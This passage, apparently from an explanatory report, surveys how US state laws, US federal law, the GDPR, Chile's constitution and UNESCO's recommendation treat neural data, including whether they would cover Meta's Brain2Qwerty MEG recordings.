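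The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body. MEG measures the brain, so it fits every definition in the table. Meta's wristband records muscle signals, so it probably isn't covered by the laws of Connecticut and Vermont but is possibly covered by California's.

Victory uses typing to show how hard it is to draw this line. The brain sends signals through the nerves to the fingers, so every keyboard log could count as neural data under a very broad definition. Under the narrower definitions, "the train leaves at noon" is sensitive data as an MEG recording but only ordinary personal data as a list of key presses, even though the key presses reveal the sentence far more accurately.

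Even where the definition fits, these laws would probably not cover the Brain2Qwerty recordings. They protect residents of the state, and the first study took place in Spain. The Next Web, citing Gizmodo, reports that the second study did too, but it confuses the two versions elsewhere in the article. State privacy laws also commonly exempt research on human volunteers and data that a company has properly de-identified.

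Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that Vermont's law applies to any company that handles sensitive data from at least 3,000 consumers, or personal data of any kind from at least 35,000. Meta almost certainly passes the second threshold through its social networks alone, so if it sold a brain-sensing headset to consumers in Vermont, the law would protect their recordings however few people bought one.

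Vermont's law also has some of the strictest limits on reuse. A company needs the customer's consent, and its use of the data must be "reasonably necessary" for the purpose for which it was collected. Cooley concludes that a company couldn't use brain data from a meditation app to sell advertising. It is less clear whether the company could train its own AI models on the data. Customers can't sue under the law, so they would depend on the state's attorney general to enforce it. In Montana, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), companies need express consent to use such data for research or marketing.

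Delaware's law partly addresses Ienca and Farahany's objection that legislators protect raw data and neglect inferences. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), the law treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal something in a sensitive category, such as a health condition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* adds that companies can sell sensitive data only if the customer agrees and the sale is strictly necessary for a service the customer requested.

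In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 1883, which would stop employers from using AI tools to collect workers' neural data, with an exception for safety, according to HR Dive. The governor appears to have signed it, since the law firm Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) described California in November as breaking new ground on the subject. But he vetoed a general ban on selling sensitive data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

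### Federal and international rules

The United States had no federal law on neural data as of mid-2026, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). It explains that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers brain data from medical care but not from most consumer devices. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but this gives narrower protection than the state laws. In September 2025 three senators introduced the MIND Act, which would require the FTC to study how to protect measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems. The Act wouldn't itself restrict what companies do with this data.

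The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers brain recordings as personal data if someone could reasonably link them to a person. It has no separate category for neural data, but stricter rules apply if the recordings reveal something about health or are used to identify someone. The regulation almost certainly applied when the BCBL made its recordings in Spain, because the centre knew who the volunteers were. Whether it still applies to the public files depends on how easily someone could identify the volunteers from them, and the McGill results make it harder to call any MEG recording fully anonymous. The GDPR is also fairly permissive about scientific reuse, because it treats research with suitable safeguards as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data.

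Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it, wording broad enough to include decoded text. Its Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023 in a case that Guido Girardi, a former senator, brought against the American company Emotiv over an EEG headset he had bought. Emotiv had kept his brain data for research in a form it described as anonymised. The court ordered the company to delete the data and held that research use required his specific consent. Under that reasoning, a general agreement to take part in a typing study might not be enough to justify releasing the recordings for any non-commercial use.

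UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Under it, governments should treat neural data as sensitive and similarly protect other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer a person's mental state. The definition of neural data is broad enough to include MEG recordings and signals from wearable devices. The recommendation isn't binding, so it protects volunteers and consumers only where governments write it into law.
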